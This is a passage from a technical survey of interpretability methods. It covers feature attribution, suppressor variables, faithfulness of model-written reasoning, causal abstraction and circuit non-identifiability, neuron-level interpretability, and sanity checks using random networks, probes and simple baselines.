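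The theorem limits what a user can infer about nearby inputs from the scores of attribution methods that satisfy its two requirements, as SHAP does. Some accounts overstate this result. For example, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) presents it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the refusal example, the missed payment and the bankruptcy would get one joint score, showing that removing both changes the decision.

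### Features that help only by removing noise

A score can describe a model correctly and still mislead people about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model will use age to adjust the reading. Age is then a suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the outcome itself but improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature.

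Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to three equations:

*x*<sub>1</sub> = *z* + η,  *x*<sub>2</sub> = η,  *y* = *z*

The outcome *y* is +1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one, and η is noise independent of *y*. For example, *x*<sub>1</sub> could be a blood pressure reading and *x*<sub>2</sub> the part of it due to age. The model *f* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> is always right because the noise cancels. If η is 3, a sick patient has *x*<sub>1</sub> = 4 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 3, and a healthy patient has *x*<sub>1</sub> = 2 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 3. Since *x*<sub>2</sub> is the same for both, nobody could diagnose the disease from it alone.

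But the suppressor's weight in the model is −1, as large in magnitude as the weight of the informative feature. In a slightly more general version of the example, Wilming and colleagues show that gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all assign importance to the suppressor. The closest counterfactual for the sick patient moves the values from 4 and 3 to 3.5 and 3.5, where the model's output is 0, so half of the change is to a feature unrelated to the disease.

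Haufe and colleagues therefore want methods to have what they call the statistical association property:

*x*<sub>*j*</sub> is important ⇒ *x*<sub>*j*</sub> and *y* are statistically dependent

The idea goes back to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). Haufe and colleagues argue that attributions need this property if people are to use them to check a model against expert knowledge, make scientific discoveries or choose interventions. For example, a high score for race may mean that a hiring model discriminates, or that it uses race to remove a distortion from another feature. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about watermarks in images. Attributions alone don't show whether a model relies on the watermark as a shortcut or uses it to cancel noise, and "correcting" a model that uses it to cancel noise might reduce accuracy with no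 benefit.

The problem remains even with a readable model, since anyone who reads this one will see the −1. A method can avoid it by taking the data into account. Pattern, for example, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which here gives 1 for the reading and 0 for the suppressor.

Chen and colleagues offer a possible answer to Haufe's argument, although they were writing about a dispute over SHAP. Computing *v*(*S*) requires choosing how to fill in the absent features. The interventional version fills them in independently of the features that are present, and gives credit only to features the model uses. The observational version fills in values that usually accompany the present features, and spreads credit among correlated features, including some the model never uses.

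Chen and colleagues tested both interventional and observational scores. In one experiment, they set loan applicants' features to the average, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they ranked the features by interventional scores. In another, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and they identified more of the 40 with the observational scores. They conclude that the choice depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data.

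By this reasoning, −1 correctly describes how the model computes its output, but not what is associated with the disease. Haufe and colleagues accept that counterfactuals can identify changes that alter a model's output, but object to treating those changes as advice about the real outcome. Switching to observational SHAP does not solve the problem, because it also assigns importance to the suppressor, as Wilming and colleagues show.

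The association property excludes features that are informative only in combination. Suppose *y* is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Each coin alone is independent of *y*, so neither can count as important under the property, even though together they determine *y*. Wilming and colleagues leave such interactions to future work. The property is a useful safeguard when a user wants to know whether a single feature is associated with an outcome, but it is too strict as a general definition of importance.

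### How often methods disagree

With so many definitions in use, methods often give conflicting results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with attribution methods. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most compared the top features, their order and their signs rather than the raw numbers, which they knew were on different scales. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

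Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on several types of data. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which has 20 features. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of the top words at the same rank. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, but two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

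On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients agreed with gradient times input. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Their definitions would suggest this, because the first pair measures how the output responds to small changes in the input and the second measures contributions relative to a baseline.

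Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually makes no sense, since the methods rest on different assumptions. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to differences in how methods fill in absent features and how they credit features that act together. Disagreement between methods is a sign of error only if they are meant to measure the same thing. Few practitioners seem to approach it this way. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or said they did not know.

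*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions and found that 35.4% of the pairs had clearly different attributions, with a rank correlation below 0.5. The rate ranged from under 20% on a simple banknote dataset to over 60% on a text dataset with 856 features. Under the first of Jacovi and Goldberg's assumptions, this would count against the attribution method, but a better explanation may be that the models work differently. Some were linear, and others were built from decision trees, which can use interactions between features that a linear model cannot.

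### Attention weights and written reasoning

Such assumptions also lay behind a dispute about attention weights, which set how much information a language model takes from each word in a text. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation. As Jacovi and Goldberg recount, Jain and Wallace challenged this in 2019 by looking for different attention weights that would lead to similar decisions on the same text. Their test depended on the assumption that similar decisions on similar inputs should get similar explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter criticized this test and relied more on comparing whole models that make the same predictions. They trained new models to copy the original's decisions while giving different explanations, and also found that some attention weights carry useful information about a model's behavior. Moshkovitz and colleagues say the dispute lasted so long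 because "faithful" had no single meaning.

The problem is worse for the reasons that language models write out. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, examined seven ways of measuring whether such reasons are faithful. They rest on quite different ideas:

| Approach | The written reasons are unfaithful if |
|---|---|
| Corrupting the reasoning (three versions) | The answer stays the same when researchers cut the reasoning short, add mistakes or replace it with dots |
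| Paraphrasing | The answer changes when researchers reword the reasoning |
| Counterfactual edits | An extra word in the question changes the answer, but the reasons don't mention it |
| Simulatability | The reasons don't help someone predict the answer |
| Comparing contributions (CC-SHAP) | Different parts of the question contribute to the answer and to the reasons |

One response can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a model writes an accurate account of a loan applicant's debt problem and then refuses the applicant because of those debts, but would have refused for the same reason without writing anything. Cutting the account short doesn't change the refusal, so the account is unfaithful by the first criterion. But it helps a reader predict the refusal, so it passes on simulatability. The first criterion tests whether the model needs the text to reach its answer, while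 simulatability concerns what a reader can learn from the text. Arcuschin and colleagues applied the idea behind counterfactual edits by varying the religion of loan applicants.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures by creating cases where they knew the right answer. They edited one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. When asked whether Paris is the capital, both copies should say no, but for different reasons. For the first copy, a good measure should score the reason "Berlin is the capital" higher than "London is the capital". Across four tasks of this type and two language models, all seven measures often did no better than chance.

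In the main experiments, the researchers supplied the new facts in the prompt and generated the reasons separately, so the results may not carry over exactly to reasons a model writes for itself. But the mismatches were deliberate and obvious to any reader, so if a measure misses them, a high score on it is weak evidence that a model's own reasons are faithful.

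## Defining features, concepts and circuits inside a model

Researchers who do not trust a model's written reasons can instead study its internal computation, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. None of the field's four basic terms (concept, feature, mechanism and circuit) has an agreed definition.

### What counts as a feature

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, propose these definitions:

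- A concept is a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, such as "missed payment". People need not have a word for it.
- A feature is a geometric structure in the model's activations, such as a direction, that predicts when a concept is present and affects the model's behavior in ways related to that concept.
- A mechanism is the organization of activations and computations that together produce a behavior.
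- A circuit describes a mechanism as a set of parts, such as attention heads or features, and the connections between them.

These definitions leave open what counts as a single concept. "Missed payment" and "bankruptcy" could be two concepts or two cases of one, "bad credit history". Researchers also use "circuit" in more than one way. Some look for the smallest set of parts that reproduces an ability across a whole dataset, while others trace how a model reached one particular answer. A circuit that correctly explains one refused loan might still be useless for predicting the next hundred decisions.

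The disagreement over features is partly about how networks store information. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three hypotheses, which correspond to the first three rows of this table. The last row is a practical definition that many researchers use.

| A feature is | Evidence that a loan model has a feature for missed payments |
|---|---|
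| A neuron, or a separate group of neurons | The neuron is active when an application mentions missed payments, and overwriting it changes the decision |
| A direction | A weighted sum of many activations tracks missed payments, and adding the direction makes refusal more likely |
| Any structure, including a curved one | Some more complicated function of the activations tracks missed payments, and altering its value changes the decision |
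| An entry in a sparse autoencoder | The entry is active on passages about missed payments, and turning it up or down changes the decision |

Whether an experiment has found a feature depends on the definition used. When Tripathy and Buckmann looked for race in a mortgage model, they found a direction that turned approvals into refusals, but no autoencoder entry that stood for race. The model therefore has a race feature by the definition in the second row but not by the one in the fourth. It is unclear whether it has one under Barez and colleagues' definition, because Tripathy and Buckmann had to magnify the direction 40 times to turn approvals into refusals.

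Barez and colleagues consider the linear view a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Linear classifiers can read many concepts from activations, and adding a direction often changes behavior as expected, but researchers have also found concepts that models store in non-linear ways. Even a direction that works may capture only part of how a model represents a concept. For example, researchers have found a direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request, but the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

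### Testing a proposed algorithm

A list of features doesn't show how a model combines them. For that, researchers propose an algorithm and test whether the network carries it out, using a method called causal abstraction. Suppose a small network has learned to add three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. The test has four steps:

1. Propose an algorithm. This one first computes *S* = *a* + *b*, then outputs *S* + *c*.
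2. Map each variable to a part of the network. Here the guess is that one hidden unit holds *S*.
3. Intervene on both. Take the input (1, 2, 3), whose sum is 6, and a second input, (4, 5, 7), for which *S* is 9. In the algorithm, run the first input but set *S* to 9. In the network, run the first input but overwrite the chosen unit with its value from the second.
4. Compare the outputs. The algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should too.

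Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report the share of matches, the interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*f*(*x*; *h* ← *h*(*x′*)) = *A*(*x*; *S* ← *S*(*x′*))]

Here *f* is the network, *A* is the algorithm, *x* and *x′* are the two inputs, *h* is the activation of the chosen part, and the bracket is 1 when the outputs agree. Activation patching also overwrites activations, but in its basic form it only shows that a part affects the output, whereas causal abstraction predicts the exact output. Causal abstraction also detects when a unit holds *a* + *b* but the network doesn't use it, because overwriting that unit would leave the output at 6.

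The result depends on the map. These three invented networks all add correctly:

| Network | Hidden units | Output | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | *u*<sub>1</sub> = *a* + *b*; *u*<sub>2</sub> = *c* | *u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub> | Overwriting *u*<sub>1</sub> gives 12 |
| Mixed | *u*<sub>1</sub> = (*a* + *b*) + 2*c*; *u*<sub>2</sub> = 2(*a* + *b*) − *c* | (3*u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub>)/5 | Overwriting *u*<sub>1</sub> gives 14.4 and overwriting *u*<sub>2</sub> gives 7.6, but overwriting only the combination (*u*<sub>1</sub> + 2*u*<sub>2</sub>)/5 gives 12 |
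| Copying | *u*<sub>1</sub> = *a*; *u*<sub>2</sub> = *b*; *u*<sub>3</sub> = *c* | *u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub> + *u*<sub>3</sub> | Overwriting *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> together gives 12 |

The mixed network represents *a* + *b* as a direction, so a test that swaps single neurons misses it. Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search for such cases. The method rotates the activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. It finds the rotation by gradient descent, adjusting it in small steps that bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's.

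The copying network also matches an algorithm that adds *b* and *c* first. Setting that algorithm's partial sum to 12 makes it output 1 + 12 = 13, and overwriting *u*<sub>2</sub> and *u*<sub>3</sub> in the network also gives 13. Both algorithms get a perfect score on every pair of inputs, even though the network adds all three numbers at once and never computes either partial sum.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

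Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that trained networks have this problem too. They borrowed the term identifiability from statistics, where it means that the data allow only one answer. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers have set.

Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either.

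The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to test removing every possible combination of neurons and connections, and they found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, finding about 536 per circuit and 45,543 in total. They also started with just two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each would get a perfect interchange score. They found 159, with some for each algorithm.

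These totals include both different algorithms and the same algorithm in different neurons. Méloux and colleagues treat all of these as incompatible explanations. That is reasonable for someone who wants to edit the network, but someone who only wants to know which algorithm it uses could ignore many of the differences.

The problem got worse as the networks grew. Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of algorithm placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

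XOR has only four possible inputs, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that these experiments are far from a language model, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

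*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons a behavior can have more than one explanation. Underspecification means that the observations fit many explanations, as when several curves pass through the same few points. It mainly affects methods that look for patterns in activations, such as sparse autoencoders. Overdetermination means that the network contains several pathways, each sufficient for the behavior. It mainly affects methods that intervene, because removing one pathway may change nothing while another remains. Attribution scores had the same problem in the earlier example of the applicant with both a missed payment and a bankruptcy.

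### A map that fits any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues asked what happens when the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
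- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

Intuitively, if a layer keeps every detail of the input, a sufficiently flexible map can reconstruct the input, compute the algorithm's variable, and write back whatever activations lead to the right output. The researcher then attributes the map's computation to the network.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could find one in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". Their algorithm used a single intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. In a language model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before training began, although the model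 only started to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

A more flexible map can also make a finding disappear. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps fitted two of the algorithms much worse in the third layer, which suggested that the relevant information was easier to find in earlier layers. Non-linear maps showed no such difference between layers.

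Flexible maps did not always succeed. One algorithm, which copied the first input and did the rest in one step, scored about 50% with every type of map. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear map was still too small.

### Choosing between explanations

One response is to restrict the map, for example by requiring it to be linear. The name experiment supports this, since the linear map gave a low score when the model could not do the task. But a linear map will miss anything the model stores non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers have debated the same question about probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from activations, without settling it.

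A restriction doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. In the copying network, both algorithms fit without any learned map. Requiring each variable to have its own neuron would rule out both and keep the correct algorithm for the separate network, but it would also reject the correct algorithm for the mixed network. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit did not identify a unique one. They suggest a stricter rule, that an explanation must account for all of the network's states and include causal evidence that the parts it leaves out don't matter.

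Another response is to require explanations to make predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network and asks researchers to specify which questions it should answer, what form it may take, and how they will measure its errors. The questions have to go beyond more examples of the same kind, because Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps still did well on examples held out from training. Interventions can reveal more. If only one of two XOR circuits contains a certain neuron, deleting that neuron from the full network may show which circuit describes the network better, unless a backup pathway takes over.

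Researchers could also accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, which assume different underlying quantities but predict the same results. Accepting several explanations has already helped to resolve one dispute about overwriting activations. Makelov and colleagues objected that this can activate a normally dormant pathway, so that the explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that such an explanation still lets people predict and control the network.

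Whether this is good enough depends on the purpose. Suppose two circuits predict a bank's refusals equally well but locate the use of postcodes in different attention heads. Either circuit will do for an officer who only wants to forecast refusals, but an engineer who wants to stop the model from using postcodes needs to know which head to delete.

### Whether single neurons are already readable

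In late 2026, researchers disagreed about whether finding interpretable units in a language model requires tools like sparse autoencoders. The dispute was about the neurons in the model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each position in the text separately. A non-linear function acts on each neuron individually, which is a reason to expect that single neurons might be meaningful. The running total that the model passes from layer to layer has no such natural units.

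Many researchers had given up on neurons because they seemed polysemantic, meaning one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. *NeuronScope* (2026) still describes many neurons this way. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so features must share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains unproven for large language models. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

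In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that most neurons are readable as they are. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

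These figures come from different models and different tests, so the increase does not measure progress. Cammarata also notes that his estimate depends on how many weak activations he includes and on what he counts as one thing. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He regards this as a single function that expanded, but someone who saw only the final list of texts might call the neuron polysemantic.

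*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, judges neurons by what they add to the model's output instead of by what activates them. It reads these contributions with the J-lens, which *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes as a way to see which concepts a model is representing partway through its layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

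One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. A list of the texts that activate it looks incoherent, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". Barez and colleagues define a neuron as polysemantic if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing it affects behavior related to both. This neuron seems to qualify if the concepts are password cracking and the Gospels, but not if the concept is the name John.

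Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by grouping each neuron's activations according to their role in the model's computation. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic. Written descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a closely related topic.

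Tigges and colleagues also kept only the strongest 7.8% of the activations they tested, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. This supports an earlier result in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the entries of sparse autoencoders. People have fewer neurons to interpret if only a few matter at a time.

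inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has so many more neurons. By the first measure, large models are easier to read, and by the second they are harder. For someone who has to inspect the neurons behind a single answer, the second is more relevant.

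Both measures describe how a model handles ordinary text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that an explanation should also predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. It suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, on new patterns the model must learn from the prompt, and on attempts to get around the model's safety training. Descriptions that work only on familiar text would be of little use for finding unexpected behavior.

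Neurons can also be useful before we settle questions such as whether the "John" neuron has one meaning or two. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also changed a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did.

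## Control tests with random models and simple baselines

Most explanations need comparisons like the ones that Shone and Dunlap made between their neurons and other detectors of harmful text. A heat map or a list of labeled features can look convincing even when the network behind it has learned nothing, or when a much cheaper method would have done the job. Researchers can run these controls, in order, before they believe an explanation:

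| Control | What researchers do | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Apply the method to a network with the same structure but random weights | The explanations look the same or score as well |
| Random training labels | Retrain the network on data with shuffled labels | The explanations stay the same |
| Random probe labels | Train the probe on shuffled labels | The probe still scores well |
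| Removal | Delete the information that the probe found | The network behaves as before |
| Cheapest alternative | Do the same task with a simpler method | The simpler method does at least as well |

### Saliency maps of networks that have learned nothing

Saliency maps are feature attributions for images, usually drawn as heat maps over the pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. They took Inception v3, a standard image classifier, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back to the input. They recomputed the maps at each stage.

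They also shuffled the labels of training images and trained smaller networks until these had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such networks can only guess the labels of new images. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map does not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | When the weights became random |
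|---|---|---|
| Gradient | By how fast the output changes with the pixel | The map changed |
| GradCAM | By gradients at the last convolutional layer, which cover whole regions | The map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Like the gradient, but drops negative values on the way back through the network | The map did not change |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the two previous scores | The map did not change |
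| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | By contributions relative to a baseline | The map looked similar, but its signs changed |

The last row shows why looking at the maps isn't enough. Suppose five neighboring pixels have the values 0, 0, 9, 8 and 0, and a random network gives them the gradients 0.3, −0.7, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.9. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives 0, 0, 4.5, −3.2 and 0. The bright pixels still stand out, although the gradients are meaningless. In the experiment, people could still make out a bird after several stages of randomization. But when Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels by their signed scores, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

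Some maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no model or training data. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may conclude that the network recognized the bird by its shape, even though the outline came from the photograph.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass, because its maps would change with the weights.

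Whether a method fails the randomization test can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on pictures that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with models trained to name only one of them. Guided backpropagation passed this version, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from the maps of a random model. One possible reason is that a picture of a single object contains no irrelevant object, so an outline of the only object looks right for any network. The original failure still matters for similar images, since guided backpropagation could not distinguish a trained network from a random one on them, but it doesn't show that the method's maps are unrelated to the model on all data.

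### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the activations of copies with random weights. They sampled 100 entries from each autoencoder and had another language model label them. They scored each label by how well a language model could use it to recognize the tokens that activated the entry.

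The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, but in the smallest models the random versions scored lower. The scoring could detect a lack of structure, because scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

They suggest, but don't establish, that random layers may preserve much of the structure of the text. The word "payment" always enters a random network as the same vector, so an autoencoder entry can learn to track it. The label "the word 'payment'" would then accurately describe the input, but not anything the model had learned.

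A second measurement did separate the two. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely an entry's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

*H* = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *p*<sub>*t*</sub> log₂ *p*<sub>*t*</sub>

where *p*<sub>*t*</sub> is the share of the entry's activity that falls on token *t*. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit.) An entry that responds only to "payment" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, while in random models it tended to stay lower. An entry for missed payments that also responds to "arrears" and "overdue" is therefore better evidence of learning than one that responds to a single word. High entropy alone proves nothing, though, since the copies with new random vectors for every token had high entropy too.

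Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on label quality, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on recognizing a concept from one entry, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing facts. One such edit would make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people in Paris speak.

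The comparison is less damaging than it appears from these numbers. The close match on editing came from autoencoders whose directions could move during training, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That leaves a lot of room to learn, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1 and a direction can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction perpendicular to its starting point. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. On recognizing concepts, however, even completely fixed directions matched the trained autoencoder's 0.70 in one setting. With tens of thousands of random entries to choose from, some will track a given concept by chance.

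They also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Three types reproduced about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity appeared to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Someone who runs 1,000 tests at the 5% level should expect about 50 positive results even if there is nothing to find.

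*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake with BERT, an early language model, after giving it random weights. Several components of its activations correlated with whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations. But a probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance, and the correction would not remove that result, because a random network still preserves information about the words.

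The paper therefore recommends comparing a result with those from many random networks. A researcher applies the same method to *B* of them and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If 9 of 100 random networks match the trained one, *p* is 10/101, or about 0.10, which most researchers would not call significant. If none do, *p* is about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to reach a *p* of about 0.048 if none of them match.

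Researchers can randomize all of a model's weights or only some of them. Keeping the original word vectors and randomizing the layers above them can show what the trained layers add. Randomizing one block tests whether a result depends on that block, and a partly trained copy shows whether the result appears only late in training. Some of these comparisons need at most one extra run of the model, so they are practical for large models too.

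The paper's broader proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher who reports a circuit would name the alternatives it was tested against, say how much the circuit varies with the choice of texts and settings, and report every circuit that fits equally well. The paper rejects the view that the field just needs better methods, arguing that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting the size of probes, were themselves statistical corrections that researchers introduced one method at a time. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, and studies of what people understand.

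Beating random networks is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. For example, comparing the small XOR network with random weights could confirm that it had learned XOR, but not which of the 85 perfect circuits describes the network.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so it may have done the learning instead of the model. To check, a researcher can shuffle the labels, train a new probe and test it on new texts. Its accuracy should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the procedure is flawed, for instance because the researcher tried many layers and reported the one with the best test score.

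A stricter version gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing words. Suppose a probe recognizes nouns with 92% accuracy but also learns these random labels with 88% accuracy. Because the probe can memorize word labels this well, its accuracy on nouns is weak evidence about how the model represents them.

Random networks provide another comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments with 100 random networks each:

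- Sentiment in BERT. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but on no layer were they significantly better than probes on random networks. This doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Its advantage grew in later layers, and the experiment used only 1,000 sentences.
- Parts of speech in BERT. Only the middle layers beat the random networks. Much of the information was already present in the word vectors.
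- The locations of places in a small Pythia model. The word vectors alone let a probe predict about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did clearly better than random ones by the end of the network.

A probe can pass all of these tests and still find information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a loan model computes two internal values, one for income minus debt and one for whether the applicant's first name is typically female. The model approves anyone whose first value is above a threshold. A probe could read the applicant's likely gender perfectly from the second value, yet changing that value would never change a decision. Shuffled labels would not reveal this, because the information is there. A comparison with random networks might not reveal it either, since a language model used for loans could have learned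 to track gender for another purpose, such as writing "Dear Mr" or "Dear Ms".

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene. In amnesic probing, they remove the information from the activations and check whether the model's behavior changes. If it changes, the model was using the information, provided that the removal did no other damage. If the behavior stays the same, the model may not use the information, or it may have another copy elsewhere.

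### AxBench and the simplest competitors

Even a feature that depends on training and affects behavior may not be worth the effort of finding it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. It used two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, two layers in each, and 500 concepts per layer, taken from the published labels of autoencoder entries.

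For each concept, the methods that needed training data got 144 examples, half of which contained the concept. The detection tests included difficult cases, where a related word appeared in a different sense. Detection scores use the same scale as the pneumonia models' scores, where 0.5 is chance. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

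| Method | What it does | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a language model whether the concept is present, or instructs the model to include it | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of additional weights on texts with the concept | – | 0.615 |
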